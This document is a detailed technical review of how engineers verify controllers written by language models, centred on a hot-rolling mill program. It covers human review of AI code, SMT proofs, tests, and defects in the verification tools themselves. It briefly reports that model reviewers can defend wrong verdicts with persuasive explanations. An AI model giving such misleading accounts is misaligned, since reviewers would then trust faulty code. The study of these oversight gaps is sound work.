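One question shows why this was so hard. The problem says that James runs 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started planning the calculation instead of listing the facts. The earlier sentence that restates the 60 metres was an obvious choice, but it was wrong.

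This example also suggests a more modest reading of the result than Levy and colleagues' conclusion that the story people see in a trace differs fundamentally from the model's process. Deleting the sentence that repeated the 60 metres had little effect because the model could still get the figure from the problem itself. The test partly measures which sentences affect the wording of the next one, and people have no particular reason to be good at guessing that. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from the search log why a controller has a certain rule. An engineer might read a strategy about grain size, then a decision to make large early reductions, and conclude that the first led to the second. On this evidence, that conclusion is very weak without an experiment to test it.

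Dependencies in code are much easier to establish. In the hot-rolling program, a line computes the waiting time from the temperature difference, and anyone can check this dependency by changing the input and running the program.

### Whether explanations help reviewers find faults

Reviewers do want explanations. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, a 2026 study in which developers helped design ways to review AI-written changes, participants complained that coding agents don't explain why they chose a solution, what they assumed or what the alternatives were. They also complained that agents present the reliable and doubtful parts of a change in the same way, so a reviewer may have to check everything closely.

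The best controlled experiment suggests that explanations don't help much. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error unless some condition holds, such as "the returned list is sorted". Each participant saw a short function and a language model's assertion about its result, and had to decide whether the assertion was correct. Only some of the assertions came with a comment.

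The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 on a scale of 0 to 5. They did worst on an incorrect assertion about a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. The assertion kept duplicates from the first list, and only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error.

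Suppose 20 of 100 assertions are wrong. At these rates, a reviewer would accept about 59 of the 80 correct assertions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. About 15% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, compared with 20% before the review.

Comments made no significant difference to accuracy overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. But participants were less accurate with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with exact ones, and these incomplete comments also made them more confident than they were with no comment (4.25 against 3.99). Incomplete comments resemble the under-promises that Xu and colleagues' tool discards as mostly harmless. They may be harmless as documentation, but a summary that omits an exception can apparently make a reviewer more confident without making them more accurate.

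The assertions in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are very old, and the functions were short exercises. Neither makes the result much less relevant, because the experiment tested people, and a faulty line from a newer model may well be harder to spot.

In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023), an older study with more encouraging results, developers judged proposed bug fixes for twelve problems with and without explanations. Explanations raised accuracy in seven problems and lowered it in two. They also helped developers judge two incorrect fixes, so the developers weren't simply accepting any fix that came with an explanation. The tool that wrote the explanations forms hypotheses about a bug and tests them by running the program. The explanations may have helped because they showed reviewers what the program did as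 well as what the model thought of it. If so, adding simulated examples to a controller's rationale would make it more useful, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Other experiments measured whether people accept AI-written work, not whether they judge it correctly. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem, then showed them an AI solution that they could borrow from. Programmers borrowed more when the solution had comments, whatever their level of expertise. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people nine real code changes, each with GPT-4o's recommendation to accept or reject it. Participants trusted the system most when it listed its reasons and linked them to particular pieces of code, but they followed its recommendation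 most often, 89% of the time, when it only listed its reasons. Gao and colleagues suggest that the fuller explanations may have prompted people to question the recommendation, but lower agreement with GPT-4o doesn't show that anybody caught more mistakes.

Text can also affect where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised and mostly concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They found more minor faults than developers working alone, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Even a review that listed every planted fault saved none, because the developers still had to check each comment against the code. A controller's rationale could direct attention in a similar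 way, although it isn't a list of faults. The hot-rolling comments discuss force and temperature, and a reader who followed them might never consider torque.

So explanations seem to have a more consistent effect on how readily people accept code than on how well they find faults in it. An engineer can't count on a rationale to make the review more accurate.

### Code first or rationale first

Kaufman and colleagues watched ten more programmers judge five assertions each while thinking aloud. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer read the English description first and then checked the code. In 7 cases the programmer started with the code, and in 10 went back and forth. Kaufman and colleagues don't report how accuracy varied with the order, so we can't tell from their results whether it's better to read the code before the rationale or after it.

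Tufano and colleagues' results weakly support reading the code first, because developers who started from a text looked at fewer places they had chosen themselves. But every programmer in Li and colleagues' experiment worked on the problem before seeing the AI's solution, and comments still increased how much they borrowed from it. Forming a view first evidently doesn't remove the influence of comments, though it may reduce it. Neither experiment compared reading the code first with reading the rationale first, so there is no good basis for recommending either order.

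How people check seems to matter more than where they start. The ten programmers made 11 mistakes, 7 of them in the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition. When they tried an example that should break the assertion, they were usually trying to confirm a suspicion they already had. With so few people, this is only suggestive, but it supports the low-effort habit of picking a set of measurements, writing down what the controller should do, and then tracing the code, even when everything looks right.

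### Whether anyone needs to read the code

Programmers disagree about whether to read AI-written code. The best argument for reading it is that readers notice things nobody thought to test. A test of the hot-rolling program might check that high force leads to low speed, and the program would pass. But someone would have to read the code to notice that it never uses torque, or that a placeholder makes the first rolling pass run at top speed.

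But readers miss a lot. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, the programmer Mark Seemann (2026) says his first reaction to the idea of not reading code was to wonder how anyone would know it was correct. He soon dismissed this as a knee-jerk reaction, because reading never guaranteed correctness either. The results from Kaufman and colleagues support him on this.

A second argument is that people can't read fast enough. Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, cites research on code review to argue that a reviewer can cover at most about 400 lines an hour and tires after an hour. He guesses that most people can manage about two such sessions a day, so an honest review would limit a developer to fewer than 1,000 lines. He thinks that if AI-written code needs this much review, the tools save little effort, but he doesn't conclude that people should stop reading it.

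For controllers, this argument depends on which programs somebody has to read. Siboni and colleagues audited 174 programs and say that manual inspection doesn't scale to that many, but they recommend using only three to five programs together and picking the best for each job by simulation. If each program had 60 lines, about the length of the lander program that Guo and colleagues evolved, reading all 174 would take 26 hours at Depierre's top speed, or 13 working days at two sessions a day. Reading five would take 45 minutes at the same speed. Tracing the thresholds properly could easily take ten times as long, which would still be a reasonable amount of work for a steel mill. The argument is much stronger for large software projects, and for the libraries that a controller calls.

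Having another model read the code would remove the limit on volume but bring other problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 240 proposed changes. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements, and about 40% of its additional comments were worthwhile, but it found only 10% of the issues the human reviewers raised. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code, and that longer prompts can lead them to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation. Models have improved quickly since then, so current ones probably do better. A model's review still works best as a second reading, because its comments need checking too.

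The boldest position is that strong tests can replace reading. Seemann quotes Robert C. Martin, the author of the well-known programming book *Clean Code*, who wrote in July 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his AI agents produced. Martin relied instead on several kinds of tests and quality measures that the code had to pass. The best argument for this is that tests check what the program does, which is what matters in the end, and that a computer can rerun all of them after every change without getting tired. Seemann sees no obvious barrier to developing software this way, provided that it produces fewer defects than people do. (He also notes that Martin has since backed away from some of this setup.)

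Seemann himself gives the main reply, that the most common mistake in testing is leaving out a test. Siboni and colleagues proved every safety property they tried to prove about the hot-rolling program, but it still stalled because they hadn't required the slab to keep getting thinner. People who stop reading the code still have to judge whether the tests are right. Assertions are a simple kind of test, and the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues missed half of the faulty ones, so tests need careful reading too. Seemann also expects courts to hold a person responsible for a serious failure, whoever or whatever wrote the code, and the person who approved the release is an obvious candidate.

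An engineer can both read and test a program as short as the hot-rolling one. After reading the speed block, the engineer knows to run the first pass in the simulator at level 6 and again at level 2 and compare the torque, which someone with only the test results would have no particular reason to try.

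## Proving and testing what reading cannot settle

Tracing the hot-rolling program by hand covers one set of measurements at a time, and the program receives ten numbers before every pass. A proof can cover every permitted input, and automated tests can cover a few hundred in a fraction of a second. Siboni and colleagues used both on 174 programs, 18 from the search that produced their best program and 156 from a separate campaign of 15 searches.

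### The five layers of the audit

1. Structural checks. The software runs 29 checks on the program's text without executing it. They look for such things as forbidden commands, unprotected divisions and missing return values.
2. Interval analysis. The software starts from the lowest and highest value of each input and works out the lowest and highest value of everything the program calculates from them. This can show that an output never leaves its permitted range.
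3. Written specifications. The researchers wrote down 11 properties that a rolling controller should have. Three concern safety: the program must never thin the slab below its target, never exceed the limit per pass and never request a negative reduction.
4. Z3 proofs. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that proves a logical statement for all permitted inputs or finds a counterexample. A translator turns the Python code into formulas that Z3 can work on.
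5. Property-based testing. The software runs the program on 207 generated inputs and looks for violations of whatever Z3 couldn't settle. Of these inputs, 200 are random and 7 are awkward cases that the researchers chose, such as a slab 0.1 mm above its target.

Interval analysis works well on the best program's waiting time. The program either waits 1 second or multiplies a fraction between 0 and 1 by 35 and adds 5, which gives 5 to 40 seconds, so the wait always stays within the permitted 1 to 120 seconds. The method does worse when quantities depend on each other. With thicknesses from 5 to 110 mm and targets from 5 to 15 mm, it puts the thickness left to remove between −10 and 105 mm, although a slab still in the mill is never thinner than its target. For 55% of the programs, it couldn't confirm that the reduction stays in range.

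The best program passed 62 of 65 checks, with three warnings and no errors. Ten of those 62 were Z3 checks, but Z3 proved only three of the ten properties and deferred the other seven to the tests.

### How a branch becomes a formula

To prove a property, the software uses the solver to search for a violation. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every permitted input. If there is a violation, the solver returns the input values that produce it.

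Take the property "never overshoot the target". Let $h$ be the slab's thickness, $t$ the target, $r = h - t$ the thickness still to remove, and $a$ the reduction that the program requests. The property is $a \le h - t$. Let $m$ be the largest reduction that the action mask permits, and $s$ the amount that the grain-size rule asks for. Without the branch that never runs, the best program's choice of reduction becomes

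$$a = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } 0 < r \le m \\ \min(s, m) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The top line is the finishing pass. The bottom line is the grain-size rule, with its result cut down to what the mask permits. The solver also needs the range of each input and the definition of the mask, which for a limit of $L$ per pass is

$$m \le \min(L,\; 0.7h,\; h - t).$$

Then it looks for values where $a > h - t$. There are none, because $a$ equals $h - t$ in the finishing pass, and in the other case $a \le m \le h - t$. The property therefore holds.

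The cut to $m$ is essential. Without it, the solver could return a 20.05 mm slab with coarse grains and a 10 mm target. The mask permits at most 10.0 mm, slightly less than the 10.05 mm still to be removed, so the finishing rule doesn't apply. The grain-size rule then gives a reduction of $20.05 \times (1 - e^{-0.8}) \approx 11.0$ mm, which leaves the slab about 1 mm too thin. An engineer could run this case to confirm the fault.

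The actual audit proved less than this. The best program picks its reduction from the mask with a helper function that the translator can't follow, so the audit proved only that any reduction the mask permits is safe. That follows from the definition of the mask, so the three safety proofs are valid, but they would also hold for a program that picked permitted reductions at random. On a real mill, somebody would have to build and check the software that enforces the mask.

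### The results for 174 programs

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Left to testing | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three safety properties | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A thicker slab gets no smaller a reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
| Smaller grains get no shorter a wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| A higher force gets no higher a speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| The reduction responds to thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
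| The wait responds to temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| The speed responds to force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |
| A small change of input makes only a small change of output | 0 | 0 | 174 | 2 |

The remaining property, that the same inputs always give the same action, held for every program in testing. No program had a serious finding. The audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program and at most 0.24, so running time is no reason to skip it.

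The proofs about waiting time and speed do depend on the individual programs. For speed, the translator makes two copies of the program and gives them the same inputs except for force. The solver looks for a case in which the copy with the higher force sets the higher speed. A program that always rolls at the same speed passes, so the researchers also tested whether the speed responds to anything. In 92 programs, more than half, the speed never responded to force or temperature on the test inputs.

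All of these proofs also cover only the input ranges. The range for rolling force ends at 4 million newtons, which the best program uses as the mill's limit, so the proofs about speed don't cover a mill that is already overloaded. The proofs also assume that the program returns an answer. When Siboni and colleagues tried a limit of 60 mm per pass, outside the audited range, some programs from one search crashed.

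The tests also miss some violations. With a target of 5 mm and a limit of 20 mm, the best program can request a 2.0 mm pass at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. This violates the rule that a thicker slab must get at least as large a reduction, yet the program passed all its tests. It also passed the test for small changes, although its reduction drops sharply when the grain size crosses the target. Random inputs rarely fall close to a threshold, so an engineer who has read the code should add tests on both sides of each one.

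### When the verification tool is wrong

Auditing so many programs also tested the audit software, and Siboni and colleagues found five defects in it. Mistakes in the generated masks made 22 programs look faulty when they weren't, and two other defects crashed parts of the tool. The fifth was worse because it produced false proofs. In simplified form, the program contained something like this:

```
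reduction = 0
reduction = choose_from_mask(wanted, mask)
```

The translator couldn't handle the second line, so it kept the 0 from the first. Z3 then compared two copies of a program that always requested 0 mm and correctly found that a thicker slab never got a smaller reduction. The tool reported this property as proved for 63 programs, including the best one, which violates it at 7.05 mm.

The rule about waiting times had a similar fault. Its formula compared a fixed expression with itself instead of using the program's output, so the tool proved the rule for all 174 programs. After the correction, the tool proves it for 98. The translator now discards any value it can't trace, and the tests check the property instead.

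A false proof is harder to catch than a false alarm because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. One sensible precaution is to check that the tool rejects a few programs with known faults.

Tools for industrial code can fail in the same way. Many factory machines run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read their inputs, run a program and set their outputs in repeated cycles called scans. Engineers often program PLCs with ladder diagrams, which resemble electrical circuits. In *K-ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) built an independent model of this language that can run the diagrams, and compared it with a verifier called ESBMC-PLC on 13 programs. Their results matched on ten. The verifier was wrong on the other three, each time because of a timer.

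One of these programs controls a stairwell light. A sensor detects a passer-by, and a timer keeps the light on for a while after. The written property allows the light to be on only while the sensor or the button state is on, so the program violates it as soon as the person has gone. The verifier warned that it did not model the timer, skipped it and reported that the program was safe. The property is arguably what needs correcting, since the timer is meant to keep the light on, but the engineer would have needed a correct verdict to discover the conflict.

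The other two cases were versions of a traffic-light program. The verifier reported that both directions could be green at once, because it let the four timers take any combination of values, including impossible ones. Dantas and colleagues also made mistakes at first. Their timers fired one scan too early until they checked them against code that real PLCs run.

### The stall, step by step

The stall on the 2 mm job began when the slab had reached 5.400015 mm. The limit was 30 mm per pass, and each pass from there went like this:

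1. The thickness still to remove is $5.400015 - 2 = 3.400015$ mm.
2. The mask takes the smallest of 30 mm, $0.7 \times 5.400015 \approx 3.78$ mm and 3.400015 mm. Reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so the largest permitted reduction is 3.4 mm.
3. The finishing rule requires 3.400015 to be no larger than 3.4. It is larger by 0.000015 mm, so the program skips the finishing pass.
4. The grains are no larger than the target size, so the program uses its gentlest setting and asks for $5.400015 \times (1 - e^{-0.1}) \approx 0.514$ mm, which rounds to 0.5 mm.
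5. The request is below the simulator's 1 mm minimum, so the slab is still 5.400015 mm thick, and the program makes the same choice again.

This continues until the job runs out of passes, and the penalties for those passes add up. On six jobs with targets of 2 to 4 mm, the program averaged −17.2 points, while the simple hand-coded controller averaged 33.1.

The 15 nanometres triggered the stall, but the finishing rule's condition was fragile from the start. It requires the remaining thickness to be no larger than the permitted reduction. Since the mask never permits a reduction larger than the remaining thickness, the condition can be true only when the two are equal. An equality test on a physical measurement is likely to fail sooner or later. A small tolerance would probably fix this case.

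The safety properties couldn't catch the stall because the program violated none of them. A request of 0.5 mm isn't negative and doesn't overshoot the target or exceed the 30 mm limit. A program that always requested 0 mm would also pass all three checks. Safety properties, in the technical sense, rule out bad events, and the list of 11 included no progress property, which would require something useful to happen.

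Siboni and colleagues propose a rule that if at least 1 mm remains and the mask permits a 1 mm pass, the program must request at least 1 mm. The stalled program breaks this rule because it requested 0.5 mm with 3.4 mm to go. The proofs would not have covered the stalled job, because the audited targets start at 5 mm. But the request for 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm breaks the same rule inside the audited range, so the audit could have found the fault.

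The researchers suggest that the solver could check this property with the same simplified mask, but this seems optimistic. The mask permits a request of 0.5 mm, so it can't prove on its own that the program requests more. The solver would have to follow how the program chooses its reduction, and the translator couldn't do that for any of the 174 programs. Random tests would probably miss the fault too, because it occurs only when a slab is thin and its grains are fine, and roughly one random input in 10,000 from the audit's ranges combines the two. An engineer who has read the grain-size rule could test that combination directly and would find the fault almost at once.

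A program could satisfy the proposed property and still not finish. It could remove 1 mm per pass and run out of passes, or it could leave 0.6 mm, which is less than the smallest pass the simulator will carry out. A fuller specification would require the program to reach the target within 25 passes and never leave a remainder between 0 and 1 mm.

### How much the written properties cover

The traffic-light program that the verifier wrongly rejected had a real fault. It got stuck in its north–south phase. No safety property ruled this out, since traffic that never gets a green light can't cause a collision.

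To measure how many faults such properties catch, Dantas and colleagues also planted 60 small faults in two PLC programs, for example by reversing or removing a condition. Forty of these faults changed how the program behaved, but the safety properties supplied with the programs caught only 11 of the 40. They then wrote 15 small programs with properties designed to check the parts in question, which caught 32 of 73 faults.

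An engineer can run the same experiment on any controller by planting faults and counting how many violate the specification. This takes little effort and helps find missing properties. One obvious fault to plant in the hot-rolling program is to change every reduction to zero, which would go undetected because the three safety properties would still hold.

Written properties can also be wrong. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had PLC engineers review a published set of 117 programming tasks that came with formal properties. In the initial review, the engineers found defects in 43 of them. The corrected defects included wrong constants, contradictions and statements that are true of any program.

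### What a proof about the code leaves open

None of the 11 rolling properties concerns the load on the mill. The three safety properties cover the actions that the program requests, not the forces that result. The best program could therefore outscore the hand-coded controller 55.5 to 41.0 and overload the mill 13 times, compared with the controller's 4, without violating any of the three.

Force and torque depend on how the steel responds, so proving a limit on them requires a model of the plant as well as the program. So does proving stability, which means that the closed loop settles instead of oscillating or drifting away.

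A simple heating and cooling system shows the difference. Let $e_t$ be the room's temperature error at minute $t$, and suppose that each minute the program changes the temperature by $k$ times the error, in the direction of the target. Then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k e_t = (1-k)\,e_t.$$

To prove that the room settles, an engineer needs a Lyapunov function that keeps decreasing, and $V = e^2$ works here. Each minute multiplies $V$ by $(1-k)^2$, which is less than 1 whenever $k$ is between 0 and 2. With $k = 1.5$, an error of 1 degree becomes −0.5, then 0.25, and keeps shrinking toward 0.

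Now suppose that the sensor reading arrives one minute late. The program is the same, but the closed loop becomes

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k e_{t-1},$$

which settles only if $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 1.5$ and a starting error of 1 degree, the errors are now −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and 3.63, and the swings keep growing. Nobody who studied only the code could have told these two cases apart.

An error in the plant model can also make the system unstable. If the equipment is 40% stronger than the model assumes, then even with no delay, each minute multiplies the temperature error by $1 - 1.5 \times 1.4 = -1.1$, so the temperature swings get wider. An engineer can guard against this by proving stability for a range of equipment strengths instead of a single value.

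Reachability analysis can account for sensor error by calculating, step by step, every state the plant could reach. Suppose that $k = 0.5$, the room starts within 1 degree of its target, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 degrees. If the room is at most $b$ degrees from its target now, it is at most $0.5b + 0.1$ degrees away a minute later. The bound falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 degrees, and approaches 0.2. The room may never settle exactly on its target, but it can't leave these bounds. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies a more general form of the method to controllers that know the plant's state only approximately.

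For hot rolling, reachability seems the more useful method. A job lasts at most 25 passes, so long-run behavior matters less than whether any pass can overload the mill. But the analysis would need the physics in a form it can handle, such as a short equation, and PyRolL is a large simulator. Siboni and colleagues relied on simulation instead. Their runs with random measurement errors covered only three ordinary jobs, each repeated three times at each error level.

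### Certificates written by language models

A Lyapunov function is often hard to find but easier to check. This suits a language model, because a wrong guess does no harm if a reliable checker rejects it. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) had a language model propose such functions, along with a controller where the task required one. SMT solvers checked the proposals, and the system sent whatever the solvers couldn't settle to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The system verified 81 of 105 problems, compared with 63 when the model had only one attempt and no feedback.

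In one example, the plant has two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never enter a circle of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and a barrier certificate, a function that marks out a boundary the plant can't cross:

$$B(x) = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2.$$

$B$ is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. The starting region lies inside this circle, and the forbidden region lies outside. The remaining step is to show that the plant always moves inwards from the circle. The solver ran out of time on this step because the equations contain a cosine. The model then wrote a Lean proof that $B$ increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle, and Lean accepted the model's third attempt.

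The exactness of the checks matters, even when the tolerances are small, as the 15 nanometres showed. Some solvers give approximate answers, and some methods leave out a small region around the point where the plant should settle. Cao and colleagues tried five earlier methods on the problems each could handle. Together these methods verified 19 systems by their own standards, but only 11 of those passed under exact conditions.

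Another approach has the language model write the specification instead of the controller. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), a model translated a plain-language task, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, into a formal one. Conventional software then divided the plant's possible states into a finite number of cells and calculated a controller that is correct by construction. A second model checked the translation. The success rate was 80%, compared with 20% when a model handled the task directly. The guarantee covers only the formal task, so if the translation is wrong, the controller is proven correct for a task the user didn't ask for.

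### Checking generated PLC code

Industry already has formal tools for PLC programs. According to *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026), the most mature open-source one is CERN's PLCverif, which has been in production since 2019. It passes a program and the properties to be checked to a model checker.

Tu and colleagues used PLCverif to judge code from seven language models on the 117 corrected tasks. With their system, which lets a model compile and test its code before delivery, an average of 72.6% of programs passed. But a program passed if at least 80% of its properties held, so it could pass while violating one of them. In a separate collection of the system's programs, the checker reached no verdict on any property of the 32 that used a common type of timer. This is a serious gap because delays are a basic part of industrial control.

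Papers in this field use "verified" for very different amounts of evidence. *AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a controller that has passed a syntax check and some checks from control theory, before any tuning in simulation. *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026) uses it for a controller that has passed a set of tests. Between 14% and 45% of the robot controllers passed, depending on the model that wrote them. Both kinds of check are reasonable, but neither is a proof about all inputs, so an engineer who reads "verified" should ask what the checks covered.

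Tests also have to check a program at the right moments. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated PLC programs with reference programs after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. One faulty program was supposed to shift four bits by one place, from 1111 to 0111. It produced 0000, and a reset two scans later hid the mistake. On a real machine, a wrong output that lasts for two scans could still start a motor. In a sample of 157 faulty programs, checking only the final scan missed 98, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

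Comparing outputs still doesn't show what happens to the plant. Du and Chan call for closed-loop tests, and *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides one for simulated factory equipment. In a typical failure, the program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece. Because the commands come in the right order, a check of the code alone could easily miss the fault.

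Kim and colleagues tested 100 tasks under 473 sets of conditions. Programs that GPT-5.5 wrote in one attempt succeeded in 84% of the easy cases but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which separate jobs share equipment. In the hard motion-control cases, 65% of runs broke a safety rule. The equipment was simulated, and the researchers haven't compared it with real machines. Newer models may well do better.

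Four systems that add their own checking and repair to GPT-5.5 gave no consistent improvement. One produced a program that satisfied every property the system had generated for it but still got stuck. The program had to hand a workpiece to a receiver and would not release it until the receiver's sensor confirmed its arrival, but the sensor could confirm this only after the release. The properties contained the same mistake, so the checker found nothing wrong. Running the program once with the simulated plant revealed the fault.

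## Keeping, changing or rejecting parts of the design

Once an engineer has found a fault, they must decide whether to edit the controller, replace part of it or use another one. Editing is practical when a person can identify what each number does, which is common in code but rare in trained networks. In *LLM-Driven Heuristic Synthesis for Industrial Process Control*, an earlier version of the hot-rolling paper, Siboni, Kiamousavi and Scharifi (2026) argue that an expert can change specific thresholds in their program before deployment. Some neural networks can be edited too. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), language models wrote the weights of a network that steers a real tractor. Only a few weights are active on each signal path, and they work like the gains of a classical controller, so the researchers could check each edit with ordinary control theory.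 Siboni, Kiamousavi and Scharifi's claim that nobody could make such changes to a neural network is therefore too strong.

### Removing a part or changing a number

The simplest experiment is to remove one part, rerun the same simulated jobs and compare the results job by job. For example, an engineer could replace the hot-rolling program's speed block with a constant speed level of 5, then rerun the 81 cases, across which the original program overloaded the mill a total of 13 times. If the count stays at 13, the block isn't protecting the mill in those cases.

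Changing a threshold works the same way. The speed block slows the rolls when the force on the previous pass exceeded 70% of the mill's limit. Lowering this to 60% moves the threshold from 2.8 to 2.4 million newtons, so it affects only passes that follow one with a force between those values. The change might not help much, because most of the violations were for torque, which the block doesn't use.

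Bosio and Mueller made a fair comparison of this kind when they added two lines to their ball-in-cup program. They used the same random seed for both versions, so the edited program should have faced the same starting positions as the original. But they also printed a simplified formula that leaves out the program's unreachable branches, and it doesn't match the code. The code raises the cup when the ball's height is below −0.2, whereas the formula raises it below 0.2. If the ball is moving slowly at height 0 and the cup is moving quickly to the right, the code lowers the cup and the formula raises it. The error didn't affect the results, because the tests used the original code plus the two new lines. But an engineer who installed the formula would have had a different, untested controller.

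### Replacing a part with a trusted rule

Some requirements are simple enough that an engineer can write the rule directly. In *Advanced automatic pass schedule design for hot rolling by coupling reinforcement learning*, Idzik, Gerlach and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose the passes that take a slab from 140 mm to 25 mm. In earlier work, the network had to learn to stop at the target thickness, and it didn't always succeed.

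Idzik and colleagues used a fixed rule, rather than the network, to make that decision. Before each pass, the rule calculates the largest reduction that the rolls can grip and that won't crack the steel (about 40% of the current thickness). If the steel is closer than that to its target thickness, the rule lowers the maximum to the remaining difference. At 30 mm, with a target of 25 mm, the cracking limit would allow a reduction of 12 mm, but the rule allows only 5 mm. Even the network's first schedule reached 25 mm exactly, though it took 18 passes. After 20,000 practice schedules, the network needed 8.

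The action mask in the hot-rolling study contains much the same rule, but the slab on the 2 mm job never reached its target. The rule stops a slab from getting too thin, but it doesn't ensure that the slab reaches its target thickness. Idzik and colleagues' network could choose reductions of any size, including very small ones. The simulator in the hot-rolling study works in steps of 0.1 mm and ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so a slab can be left with excess thickness that the controller can't remove.

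### Two repairs of the stall

The stall began with 3.400015 mm left to remove. This was just over the largest permitted reduction of 3.4 mm, so the program skipped its finishing pass and kept requesting 0.5 mm. It seems natural to repair this by adding a small tolerance to the comparison or by making the program request at least 1 mm. Nobody ran either repair. The illustration that follows is worked by hand from the simulator's published rules, and assumes that the simulator removes exactly what the program requests and that the grains stay no larger than their target size.

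With a tolerance of 0.001 mm, the finishing rule applies if the remainder is no more than 0.001 mm above the permitted reduction:

1. The remainder of 3.400015 mm is below 3.401 mm, so the program makes its finishing pass.
2. Reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, so it requests 3.4 mm. The mask permits this, and the simulator carries it out because it is above 1 mm.
3. The slab is now 2.000015 mm thick.
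4. The job ends when the slab reaches its target of 2 mm.

If the simulator checks the last condition exactly, the slab is still 15 nanometres too thick, the mask permits no further reduction, and the program stalls again. The published rules give no tolerance for finishing, but there probably is one. The hand-coded controller finished all eight search scenarios, and Siboni and colleagues report a mean thickness error of 0.04 mm for it. The mask should prevent the controller from going below the target, so the simulator presumably accepted some slabs that were slightly too thick. An engineer could check this by reading one line of the simulator's code.

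The small tolerance also doesn't cover a case that the audit had already found. At 7.05 mm with a 5 mm target, 2.05 mm remains and the mask permits 2.0 mm. The 0.05 mm difference is larger than the tolerance, so the program still skips the finishing pass and requests 0.7 mm, which the simulator ignores.

Widening the tolerance to 0.1 mm would catch this case but create a new risk. If 3.46 mm remained and the program rounded to the nearest step, it would request 3.5 mm, which is 0.04 mm too much. The mask would block this request in the simulator, so a simulated test might not reveal the mistake, but a mill without the mask would roll the slab too thin. A safer finishing rule would request the largest permitted reduction instead of the whole remainder.

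The 1 mm minimum works differently. Whenever the program would request less than 1 mm, it requests 1 mm instead, provided the mask permits it:

| Thickness before the pass | Left to remove | Original request | Request with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.400015 mm | 3.400015 mm | 0.5 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 4.400015 mm | 2.400015 mm | 0.4 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 3.400015 mm | 1.400015 mm | 0.3 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 2.400015 mm | 0.400015 mm | 0.2 mm | The mask permits at most 0.4 mm |

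The slab gets thinner for three passes and then stops at about 2.4 mm, with a remainder too thin to roll. A finishing tolerance is unlikely to cover the gap, because the slab is 20% thicker than its target. The edited program also satisfies the progress rule that Siboni and colleagues proposed, so a proof of that rule would succeed even though the job fails.

The tolerance is the better repair for this job, but neither repair handles every remainder. If a coarse-grained slab is 60.4 mm thick, with a 30 mm target and a limit of 30 mm per pass, the program removes 30 mm and leaves 0.4 mm to remove. To prevent this, each pass would have to remove everything that is left or leave at least 1 mm for the next pass. Here the program could remove 29.4 mm and then 1 mm.

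### What an edit makes out of date

A small edit can invalidate a proof. Suppose an engineer adds the 0.001 mm tolerance and leaves the rest of the finishing rule unchanged. With a limit of 30 mm per pass, a 45.0005 mm slab with a 15 mm target has 30.0005 mm left to remove, and the mask permits 30 mm. This satisfies the edited condition, so the formula for the program's choice returns 30.0005 mm, which exceeds the limit. Rounding to a step of 0.1 mm would reduce the request to 30 mm, but a solver would correctly report a counterexample until the formula includes the rounding.

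Siboni and colleagues' audit would not detect this, because its safety proofs don't cover the program's own choice. The audit is quick, so an engineer should still rerun it after every edit, along with the simulated jobs. The edit also needs new tests, which for the tolerance would include remainders just above and below each permitted step.

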